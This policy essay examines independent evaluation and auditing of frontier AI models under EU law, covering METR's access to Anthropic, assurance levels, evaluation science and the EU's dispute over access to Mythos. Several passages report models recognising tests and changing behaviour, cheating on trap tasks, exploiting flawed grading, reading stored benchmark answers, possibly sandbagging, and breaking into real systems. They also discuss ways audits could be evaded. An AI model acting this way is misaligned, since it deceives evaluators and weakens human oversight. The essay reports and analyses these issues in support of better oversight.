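One solution is for inspectors to work on the developer's premises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company computers, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

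This arrangement makes the inspectors dependent on the company. A developer that owns the computers could record which files the inspectors open and learn what they suspect. The inspectors also get to know the people they are assessing, which can make them better informed but more reluctant to criticise. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States similarly places supervisors inside its most important banks and nuclear plants. Those supervisors have public authority, whereas METR was invited by Anthropic.

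A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads the model weights and the evaluator loads the test questions, but neither can see what the other loaded. Only the results they have agreed to release come out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft software on Nvidia chips, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

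The enclave protects the inspector from observation but restricts what the inspector can do. Both sides have to agree on the computation beforehand, so the developer can refuse a test, and an inspector who finds something odd can't freely investigate it. Both sides also have to trust the company that made the chip.

A two-tier report protects information, rather than the model, by giving the inspector the full version and the public a redacted one. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions to the Opus 4.6 report against four criteria, including their scope. This kind of review lets an outsider object to excessive secrecy, but readers of the public version have to trust the inspector's judgement of evidence they can't see. That trust is harder to justify if the developer chooses the inspector.

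### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several model versions through an interface, with filters off and chain of thought visible; some internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
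| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records and interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion; chips compromised during manufacture | Several million dollars a year |

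They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators have already shown that it works. They count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. METR received unredacted drafts and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions the report's argument depended on, but could not publish the answers.

For the companies closest to the state of the art, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. Even a small sample can expose careless or selective reporting. Auditors don't need the weights for these checks.

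Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with "reasonable assurance", the standard that the DSA already sets for platform audits. In the first round of those audits, however, several auditors accepted the company's definitions and documents, which is closer to AAL-1. A regulator that adopts the AALs should specify the tests an auditor must perform, because naming a level does little to ensure that auditors meet it.

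In their view, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to show that they had not missed anything. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry the weights out on a USB stick and leave little trace. Auditors would have to account for nearly all the company's computing power to rule out a hidden training run. They would also need automatic warnings whenever the company changed something that affected their conclusions.

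The evidence that would prove compliance is also what a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might eventually help, but they still require too much computation to be practical at scale. Brundage and colleagues thought that the upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Their admission that these levels don't yet work is more credible because several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, and so have an interest in a larger market for audits.

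### What outside evaluators received in 2026

At the start of the year, most evaluators had the same access as the public, and a few had early access through an interface for days or weeks, according to the appendix on current practice in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some developers changed the model during the test or substituted a cheaper version without telling the evaluator. Outsiders can't always find out who did the testing. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

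METR's access to Anthropic's models changed over the year. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks through an interface and received a little information from the company. The tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and could see the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

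METR (2026) also had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, half of what the Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. It ran five tasks and stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again had an interface, a questionnaire and an interview. It recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and tested an early snapshot that may have differed from the final model. Anthropic could review and edit the September and November summaries before METR approved the final versions.

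Evaluators got deeper access through projects that were not tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could leave the project without anyone learning of it. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions, including how hard to resist redactions.

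*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week study, between August and October, of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw performance data on unreleased models, figures on staff and training compute, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. The records and interviews resemble what AAL-2 requires, though METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so the size of the effect remained unclear even with inside access.

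Access to internal documents allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic on specific points. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support that section's conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By contrast, several of the platforms' auditors gave no opinion on the equivalent duties.

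In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that the most informative evidence was largely non-public material, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. This matters for the AI Office because it has stronger rights of access to the model than to a developer's files and staff.

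## Is the science of model evaluation ready to support binding findings?

Model evaluation can already support some binding findings. A regulator can prove that a developer skipped a required test, and often that a model can do something dangerous. It is much harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it behaves in real use as it did in the test. EU law doesn't require scientific certainty before the Commission acts, but the evidence has to withstand criticism from the developer's experts.

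### What a court would check

The AI Office needs different evidence for different decisions. If it fines a developer for failing to test a model, the evidence is in documents, and nobody has to measure the model. If it requests measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the request depends on the quality of that evaluation. No court has yet reviewed such an evaluation, but judgments from other fields show what judges look for.

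Judges don't repeat the technical work. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, cite a 1991 case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission must have "a power of appraisal" when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations. The Technical University of Munich wanted to import an electron microscope duty-free, but the Commission decided that a European manufacturer offered an equivalent. The Court still struck down the decision, partly because the Commission's experts didn't know enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope, and because the university had no chance to put its case to them.

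In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a merger case from 2005, the Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it covers everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. Judges could therefore annul a decision because a test contained a programming error or because the conclusion went beyond what the test measured, even though the Commission has discretion over the science.

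### Validity, reliability and saturation

An evaluation is valid if it measures what the evaluator claims. A multiple-choice exam in virology may show that a model knows the facts, but growing a virus also takes practical skill, which the exam doesn't test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they choose a test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. It treats external validity, which is whether test results also hold in the real world, as a separate question.

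A test score can also come from something other than the ability being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and obtained the stored answers. A high score is then weak evidence that the model does research well, so evaluators need to read the logs as well as the scores.

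A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks, or 40%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 26% to 54%. If the developer's risk threshold is 50%, this test can't establish whether the model exceeds it. With 500 tasks, the margin would fall to about four points, but writing 500 realistic hacking tasks is expensive.

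The grader is another source of error. Many tests use a second AI model to grade long answers, and the International Network advises evaluators to compare a representative sample of that model's grades with those of human graders. If the Commission skipped that check, the developer's experts could argue that the result reflects the grader's biases more than the tested model's ability.

A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer shows which is better. If one model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, the successor may be slightly better or much better. METR's software tasks had this problem with Claude Mythos 5. A test on which every model scores zero is equally uninformative. Regulators can use the same emissions test on cars for years, but a test of frontier models may become useless within a few releases.

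### Why a low score doesn't prove inability

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model's success rate depends on the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and any further training. Its capability is the highest rate that any combination of these could achieve, and evaluators can try only a few combinations. Suppose that with a simple prompt a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks, and with suitable tools and more time it solves 30%. An evaluator who had run only the first test could correctly report that the model can solve at least 5% of the tasks, but not that 5% is its limit.

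Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once in five. It would fall below a 50% risk threshold on one attempt and above it on five, so the threshold has to specify the number of attempts. An attacker can usually try again, which is a reason to use the five-attempt figure for hacking. The single-attempt figure is more relevant for a medical assistant that gets one chance to answer.

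The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Besides cheating, the main threat is overfitting, where evaluators adjust the set-up until it suits the particular questions. Suppose they try 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 40%, on the same 50 tasks. If the results vary independently, the top score will average about 53% by chance.

To prevent this, the International Network recommends tuning the set-up on 70% to 80% of the tasks and using the rest only for the final result. But in a test with 50 tasks, that leaves only 10 to 15. A score of 40% on 12 tasks would have a margin of error of about 28 points. Small tests can't support both thorough elicitation and a precise score, and many of the most realistic tests are small because each task takes a lot of work to build.

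The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, and at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also test the model with tools and software that match those it will have in normal use. Using likely misusers as a benchmark is sensible, though it requires guessing how skilled they are.

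It also gives the AI Office a more practical case than proving what the model can do. Inspectors can compare a developer's testing set-up with what others in the field were doing at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers this way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it recorded flexible limits on how much text the model could generate in hacking tests, and results from five attempts in some tests on weapons. If a developer had released a model based on a single attempt with a basic prompt, the Office could argue that the testing fell short of the state of the art, whether or not the model was dangerous.

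### How much testing the Commission may require

EU measures have to be proportionate, so a developer can also argue that the Commission demanded too much. Mougan and colleagues tried to turn this principle into criteria for choosing an evaluation. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre. Most of the others come from universities, research institutes and organisations that evaluate models. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) traces the work to a workshop in April 2025 and stresses that the paper doesn't commit the AI Office. The paper is still a good indication of how the Office's technical staff think.

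The principle has three parts. A measure must be *suitable*, which for an evaluation means that it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria, which can be illustrated with an attack on a hospital network. A *realistic* evaluation would include incomplete information, unusual system settings and staff who might notice the intruder. A *sensitive* one would register a meaningful improvement from one model to the next. A *specific* one would test steps that occur in such an attack, not just general programming. A *rigorous* one would meet the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability. All four are matters of degree, and the paper leaves how far an evaluation must satisfy each to case-by-case judgement.

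An evaluation is *necessary* if no other evaluation provides at least as much information at a lower burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and any intrusion on the developer, such as requiring access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupting a service. Suppose, using invented scores, that test A has an informational value of 3 and a burden of 1, test B has 6 and 4, and test C has 8 and 9. All three can be necessary, because each is the least burdensome way to get that much information. A fourth test with a value of 5 and a burden of 6 would not be necessary, because test B provides more information at a lower burden.

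Real tests don't have a single score for informational value. One test may be more realistic while another has a smaller margin of error, and somebody has to decide which matters more for the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues accept that this decision is partly a value judgement.

Finally, the evaluation must be *balanced*, so that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. A higher estimated risk justifies a more burdensome test, and so does low confidence in that estimate. A small company can object to a cost that a large one could easily absorb. Constraints that a developer imposes on itself count for less. For instance, a developer that had announced a release date two weeks away would have little basis for objecting that a four-week evaluation would delay the launch.

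Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, unintrusive tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails a simplified version of a task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and testing can stop. If it does well, or the result is unclear, evaluators move on to realistic tasks with more time and tools, and continue until they are confident enough in their risk estimate.

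This approach is weakest at the decision to stop testing. A model's clear failure in the first round is reassuring only if the evaluators elicited its capabilities properly and it did not deliberately underperform. Because the first round is meant to use few resources, evaluators will also be most tempted to cut back on elicitation there.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with one scenario where a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three published tests, all of which let the model work in repeated steps in a controlled environment.

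| Test | Task | Informational value | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit artificial flaws, with the relevant code pointed out | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of risk | Low set-up and running costs |
| BountyBench | Various stages of an attack, in conditions closer to those of security experts | Shows partial progress and where the model fails | Several systems to set up; more computing |
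| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from start to finish, in a larger and more varied set | Most realistic, with the strongest statistics | Apparently the most expensive |

They conclude that all three are suitable for this scenario, though none covers every kind of cyberattack, and that each can be necessary at some level of effectiveness. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first, and turn to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. A model that can't exploit a flaw even when the test shows it where to look is unlikely to find and exploit one in a large codebase without help. If the model succeeds, the regulator still doesn't know whether it could have found the flaw by itself.

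The comparison is useful but entirely qualitative. It gives no scores, costs or threshold at which a regulator should move to the next test. One of its authors also helped create HonestCyberEval. Such comparisons can also become outdated quickly. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 names four hacking tests, none of which is among these three. That doesn't prove the older tests are saturated, but a regulator would have to check before requiring them.

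Mougan and colleagues leave three problems to future research. Nobody has determined how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable. Regulators have no accepted method for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective, which they need to know to identify the less burdensome one. It is also unclear how to make evaluations cheaper or less intrusive without losing information, and how to weigh the trade-offs that remain.

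The second problem is the most likely to come up in court. A developer ordered to open its model weights could propose a test through an ordinary interface instead and claim the test would be just as informative. The Commission could describe what that test would miss, but it couldn't yet measure the difference. Its discretion over complex technical questions would help its case, provided it had explained its choice and used qualified experts.

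### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can recognise an evaluation and act differently as a result. According to cheema, Anthropic read its models' internal states and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't show whether that awareness made the models behave better or worse.

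*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Fable 5.2 is the generally available version of the same model as Mythos 5.2. It took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

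Across a larger set of tasks designed as traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. A regulator that relied only on the trap tasks might have concluded that Fable 5.2 was far more honest than Opus 5.5.

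Recommender systems hardly pose this problem. A feed responds to what an account watches and likes, so a simulated teenager should get the same feed as a real one with the same history. If the platform's staff identify an auditor's accounts, they can block them or show them a cleaner feed, but investigators can then look for the message or code change that proves somebody decided to do so. When a model detects a test, nobody at the company need have intended it, so a search of the company's records may turn up nothing even though the test result is misleading.

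A model's ability to recognise tests most weakens findings about its tendencies, such as whether it lies or ignores instructions. It weakens positive findings about capability less, because a model that breaks into a realistic network in a test has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed about the situation. Low capability scores are less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may hold back. A developer that relies on a low score to show that its model is harmless should therefore also have evidence that the model was trying.

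The Code of Practice requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, including by deliberately underperforming. How well they can do this is uncertain. The International Network notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring how often this happens is still an open research problem. Evidence from outside the tests can help. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in which its models broke into real systems.

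### The case for acting on imperfect tests

Algorithm auditing isn't a mature science either. Companies and auditors under the DSA have used different definitions of the same duty, and nobody has agreed on how many similar videos in a row make a "rabbit hole". Even so, the Commission has fined platforms and reached preliminary findings on TikTok's feed, mostly by showing that a company had failed to assess or reduce an obvious risk. The Commission could begin the same way with AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

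In one respect, model evaluators have better evidence than platform auditors, because their tests can be repeated. A feed depends on live data, so an auditor cannot recreate the one a user saw last month. A model's weights can stay fixed, so if the developer disputes a result, an independent laboratory can give the same version the same tasks with the same settings. Individual answers may still vary, even with randomness turned down, because the way the servers group requests can change the output, but the overall success rate should be similar if the test is large enough.

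A rerun is possible only if the developer still has the model version that the inspectors tested and the same supporting software. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all settings. Without the power to order developers to keep the tested version, the AI Office would be sensible to get their commitment before the evaluation starts.

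Regulators in other fields also act before the science is settled. The EU's precautionary principle allows authorities to restrict something that could cause serious harm, even when the evidence is incomplete. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use endangered people. The court required as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and held that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified the ban. The Code of Practice refers to the same principle for systemic risks where scientific data are lacking or poor.

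Evidence that a model has broken into realistic test networks would probably meet that standard, even if nobody could say how many criminals would use the model, but a suspicion based only on its size probably would not. Precaution can justify a temporary restriction or an order for more safeguards. It is a weaker basis for a fine, because a fine punishes past conduct and EU competition law gives the company the benefit of the doubt. The same would presumably apply to fines under the AI Act.

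### Standards and the Code of Practice in late 2026

The Code of Practice contains the most detailed EU requirements for evaluations so far. Developers that sign it promise to assess a model fully before releasing it, and to run lighter tests at chosen points during development. The full evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and test whether the safeguards withstand attack. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

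Developers must also send the AI Office a report with all relevant results, an explanation of how they elicited the model's capabilities and scored its performance, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples. Officials can therefore check some of the raw evidence themselves, whereas readers of the published DSA audits often couldn't even learn what method the auditor had used.

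But the Code doesn't set a pass mark. Each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers and adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If the AI Office disagreed, it would have no agreed measurement to cite. Following the Code also isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the law.

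Formal standards would offer more certainty, because a company that follows a harmonised EU standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Galisai (2026) lists random behaviour and immature evaluation practices among the reasons AI is hard to standardise. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, announced a plan to make their delayed AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. They adopted one on quality management in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It concerns how a company organises its work and doesn't cover how to measure what a model can do.

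For general-purpose models, the Commission decided to try out the Code before commissioning standards. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The delay is partly justified because a standard written in 2025 might have prescribed tests that are now saturated. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying how evaluators choose and validate tests instead of naming particular tests.

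The International Network's guide of July 2026 takes that approach, but it covers only tests that software can mark automatically, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and of a model's tendencies, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Those areas matter most for an attack on a hospital or an agent that escapes its test environment.

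The AI Office is still working out who is qualified to do the testing. In July 2026 it presented 19 organisations with a system for scoring outside evaluators on expertise and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the resulting report as the Office's current view, which may change. Another workshop in January 2027 will discuss evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks what such evaluators should be allowed to see, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings.

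## Who may know what an evaluation finds?

The DSA requires companies to publish many of the findings from platform oversight. Evaluators of biological, chemical or cyber risks can't be as open, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help somebody use it. A regulator therefore has to decide who may see the results. In June 2026 the EU discovered that another government could make a similar decision for it, when a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models while the EU's cybersecurity agency was negotiating access to one of them.

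### How platform oversight uses publicity

The largest platforms must publish their yearly risk assessments and audit reports. They also keep a searchable archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Platforms send their moderation decisions, and the reasons for them, to a public database run by the Commission. Vetted researchers must commit to making their results available to the public free of charge.

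Outsiders have used published audit reports and risk assessments to contradict companies and auditors. Holznagel could criticise Facebook's lenient treatment of frequent offenders because the audit report disclosed the threshold. Isola found gaps in TikTok's risk assessment by reading it. Publicity also puts pressure on the regulator, because journalists and members of parliament can ask why it hasn't acted on a publicly known problem.

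The secrets in platform oversight are mostly commercial or personal, such as the weights in a ranking formula or a teenager's viewing history. Article 42 of the DSA also lets a platform remove passages from a public report if they would weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users, but it must then send the Commission the complete report and explain the removals. Publishing a moderation rule may help spammers get around it, but the damage is usually limited.

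### Why some results are dangerous to publish

Suppose an evaluator asks a model why a procedure for growing a dangerous virus keeps failing. The question identifies a difficult step, and a correct answer explains how to get past it. A few hundred such questions with graded answers would amount to a troubleshooting manual. In a hacking test on real software, a successful answer may be a working attack. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on another.

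Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web.

| Finding | What publication could give an attacker | When publication becomes safe |
|---|---|---|
| How often a feed shows harmful videos | Very little | Immediately, without users' personal data |
| A flaw in widely used software | A way into systems that still have the flaw | After most owners have installed a repair |
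| A weakness in a common encryption method | A way to read or forge protected data | After a replacement, which may take years; data copied earlier remains exposed |
| A prompt that defeats safeguards | A way to obtain dangerous help | After developers block it, if it doesn't work on other models |
| The missing step in making a weapon | The step itself | Possibly never |

Researchers who find a software flaw routinely tell its maintainers, wait for a repair, and then publish. Nobody can issue a repair for a biological weapon, so an evaluator may have to keep some results secret permanently.

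Sensitive work can sometimes be published immediately. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

### What secrecy costs

The July results show how much outsiders can contribute. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK is easy to verify because it takes only a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. Anyone with the code can check that it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, experts must still judge whether the theorem describes the right problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports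 that Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptography specialists, spent several hundred hours checking the AES work. If a developer or regulator keeps a result secret, only the few people allowed to see it can find mistakes.

Secrecy also weakens public pressure. If the AI Office announced only that a model posed a serious risk, outsiders could not judge whether the developer's new safeguards were adequate. They also would not know if the Office found a risk and did nothing.

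A company may also be unable to defend itself. The US letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders couldn't check it without seeing the evidence. One legal expert told Bloomberg that such disputes could discourage developers from cooperating voluntarily with government testers (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

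EU procedure protects the developer better, because the Commission must send it preliminary findings before fining it and let the developer's outside lawyers and experts see the file. EU courts also limit the use of secret evidence. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the Court of Justice accepted that security might prevent an authority from showing someone all the evidence, but held that judges must then examine the evidence themselves and consider whether a summary would be enough. Disclosure to an AI developer should be easier than to a terrorism suspect, because the developer already has the model, though it could misuse the test questions. Secrecy in the EU therefore mainly disadvantages the public.

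### Confidentiality under Article 78, and other partial remedies

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, so a British or American institute could in principle repeat one of the AI Office's tests.

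Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't give outsiders any access. The Act has no counterpart to the DSA's vetted researchers, who can choose their own questions and must publish their findings. The Code of Practice asks developers to publish summaries of their risk reports, with sensitive parts removed, where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A redacted report can still be informative. Without publishing the tasks, an evaluator could disclose that a model solved 31 of 50 hacking tasks, how many attempts and which tools it had, and which version was tested. Readers could then work out the margin of error and see whether the evaluator had made a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities. They couldn't check whether the tasks were realistic or the grading was correct.

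Reviewers with security clearance could check those points. Suppose a test has 300 tasks and the evaluator graded 10% of them wrongly. A reviewer who rechecks 30 tasks at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, so a few reviewers can expose careless grading without reading the whole test. Who selects the reviewers matters more than how many there are, because a reviewer who depends on the developer or the AI Office for work may prefer not to find the error.

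An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, of a secret report. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but when the report becomes public, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. This doesn't show that the report was right.

### The EU's attempt to get Mythos

Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 and limited access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. At first, about 40 vetted US companies and selected government bodies took part. In its first month, the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. European banks and governments used some of the affected software, but no European institution could see the findings. The UK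 AI Security Institute had been able to test the model.

The EU began by asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models that month, which made Anthropic's position look worse. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier's warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the EU would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". Commission officials travelled to San Francisco on 28 May, and around the end of the month Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

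The two sides still had to agree on conditions. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that officials wanted a framework for "secure access". Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that they were also negotiating how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model. Concern about that reach was reasonable, because an agency that uses a company's hosted model to search its own networks for flaws may show the company where those flaws are.

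On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more restrictions. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

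Accounts differ on what ENISA lost. The Next Web listed it among the organisations the order cut off, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that it had gained restricted access. But at the start of June an ENISA spokesperson had described the conditions as "still being agreed", and the Commission did not confirm access until September. So ENISA most likely lost access that it had been offered but had not yet been able to use.

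The Commission objected on 14 June. Regnier accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but argued that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The Commission then took the matter to the White House. Britain also sought an exception but was told there was "zero chance" of getting one.

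Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, DW reported. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to general use, but at first only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

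On 10 September, about 100 days after Anthropic's offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The US order had been in force for only 18 of those days. Bargaining over how far ENISA could use the model took up much of the remaining time, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reached ENISA within about a week.

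The agreement restricts ENISA to defensive use and leaves out Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to verified organisations on 1 September. Techzine reported, citing an insider, that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how far safeguards affected the results.

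### Did the EU use its legal power?

ENISA got access to Mythos through negotiation. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and no report mentions a formal access decision. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's powers took effect.

Article 55 of the AI Act lists the developer's own duties, although BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and The Next Web present the testing as an inspection under that article. Under Article 92, the power to compel access belongs to the Commission, which may appoint outside experts. ENISA's defensive access lets it look for weaknesses in European systems, not evaluate whether Anthropic has complied with the law.

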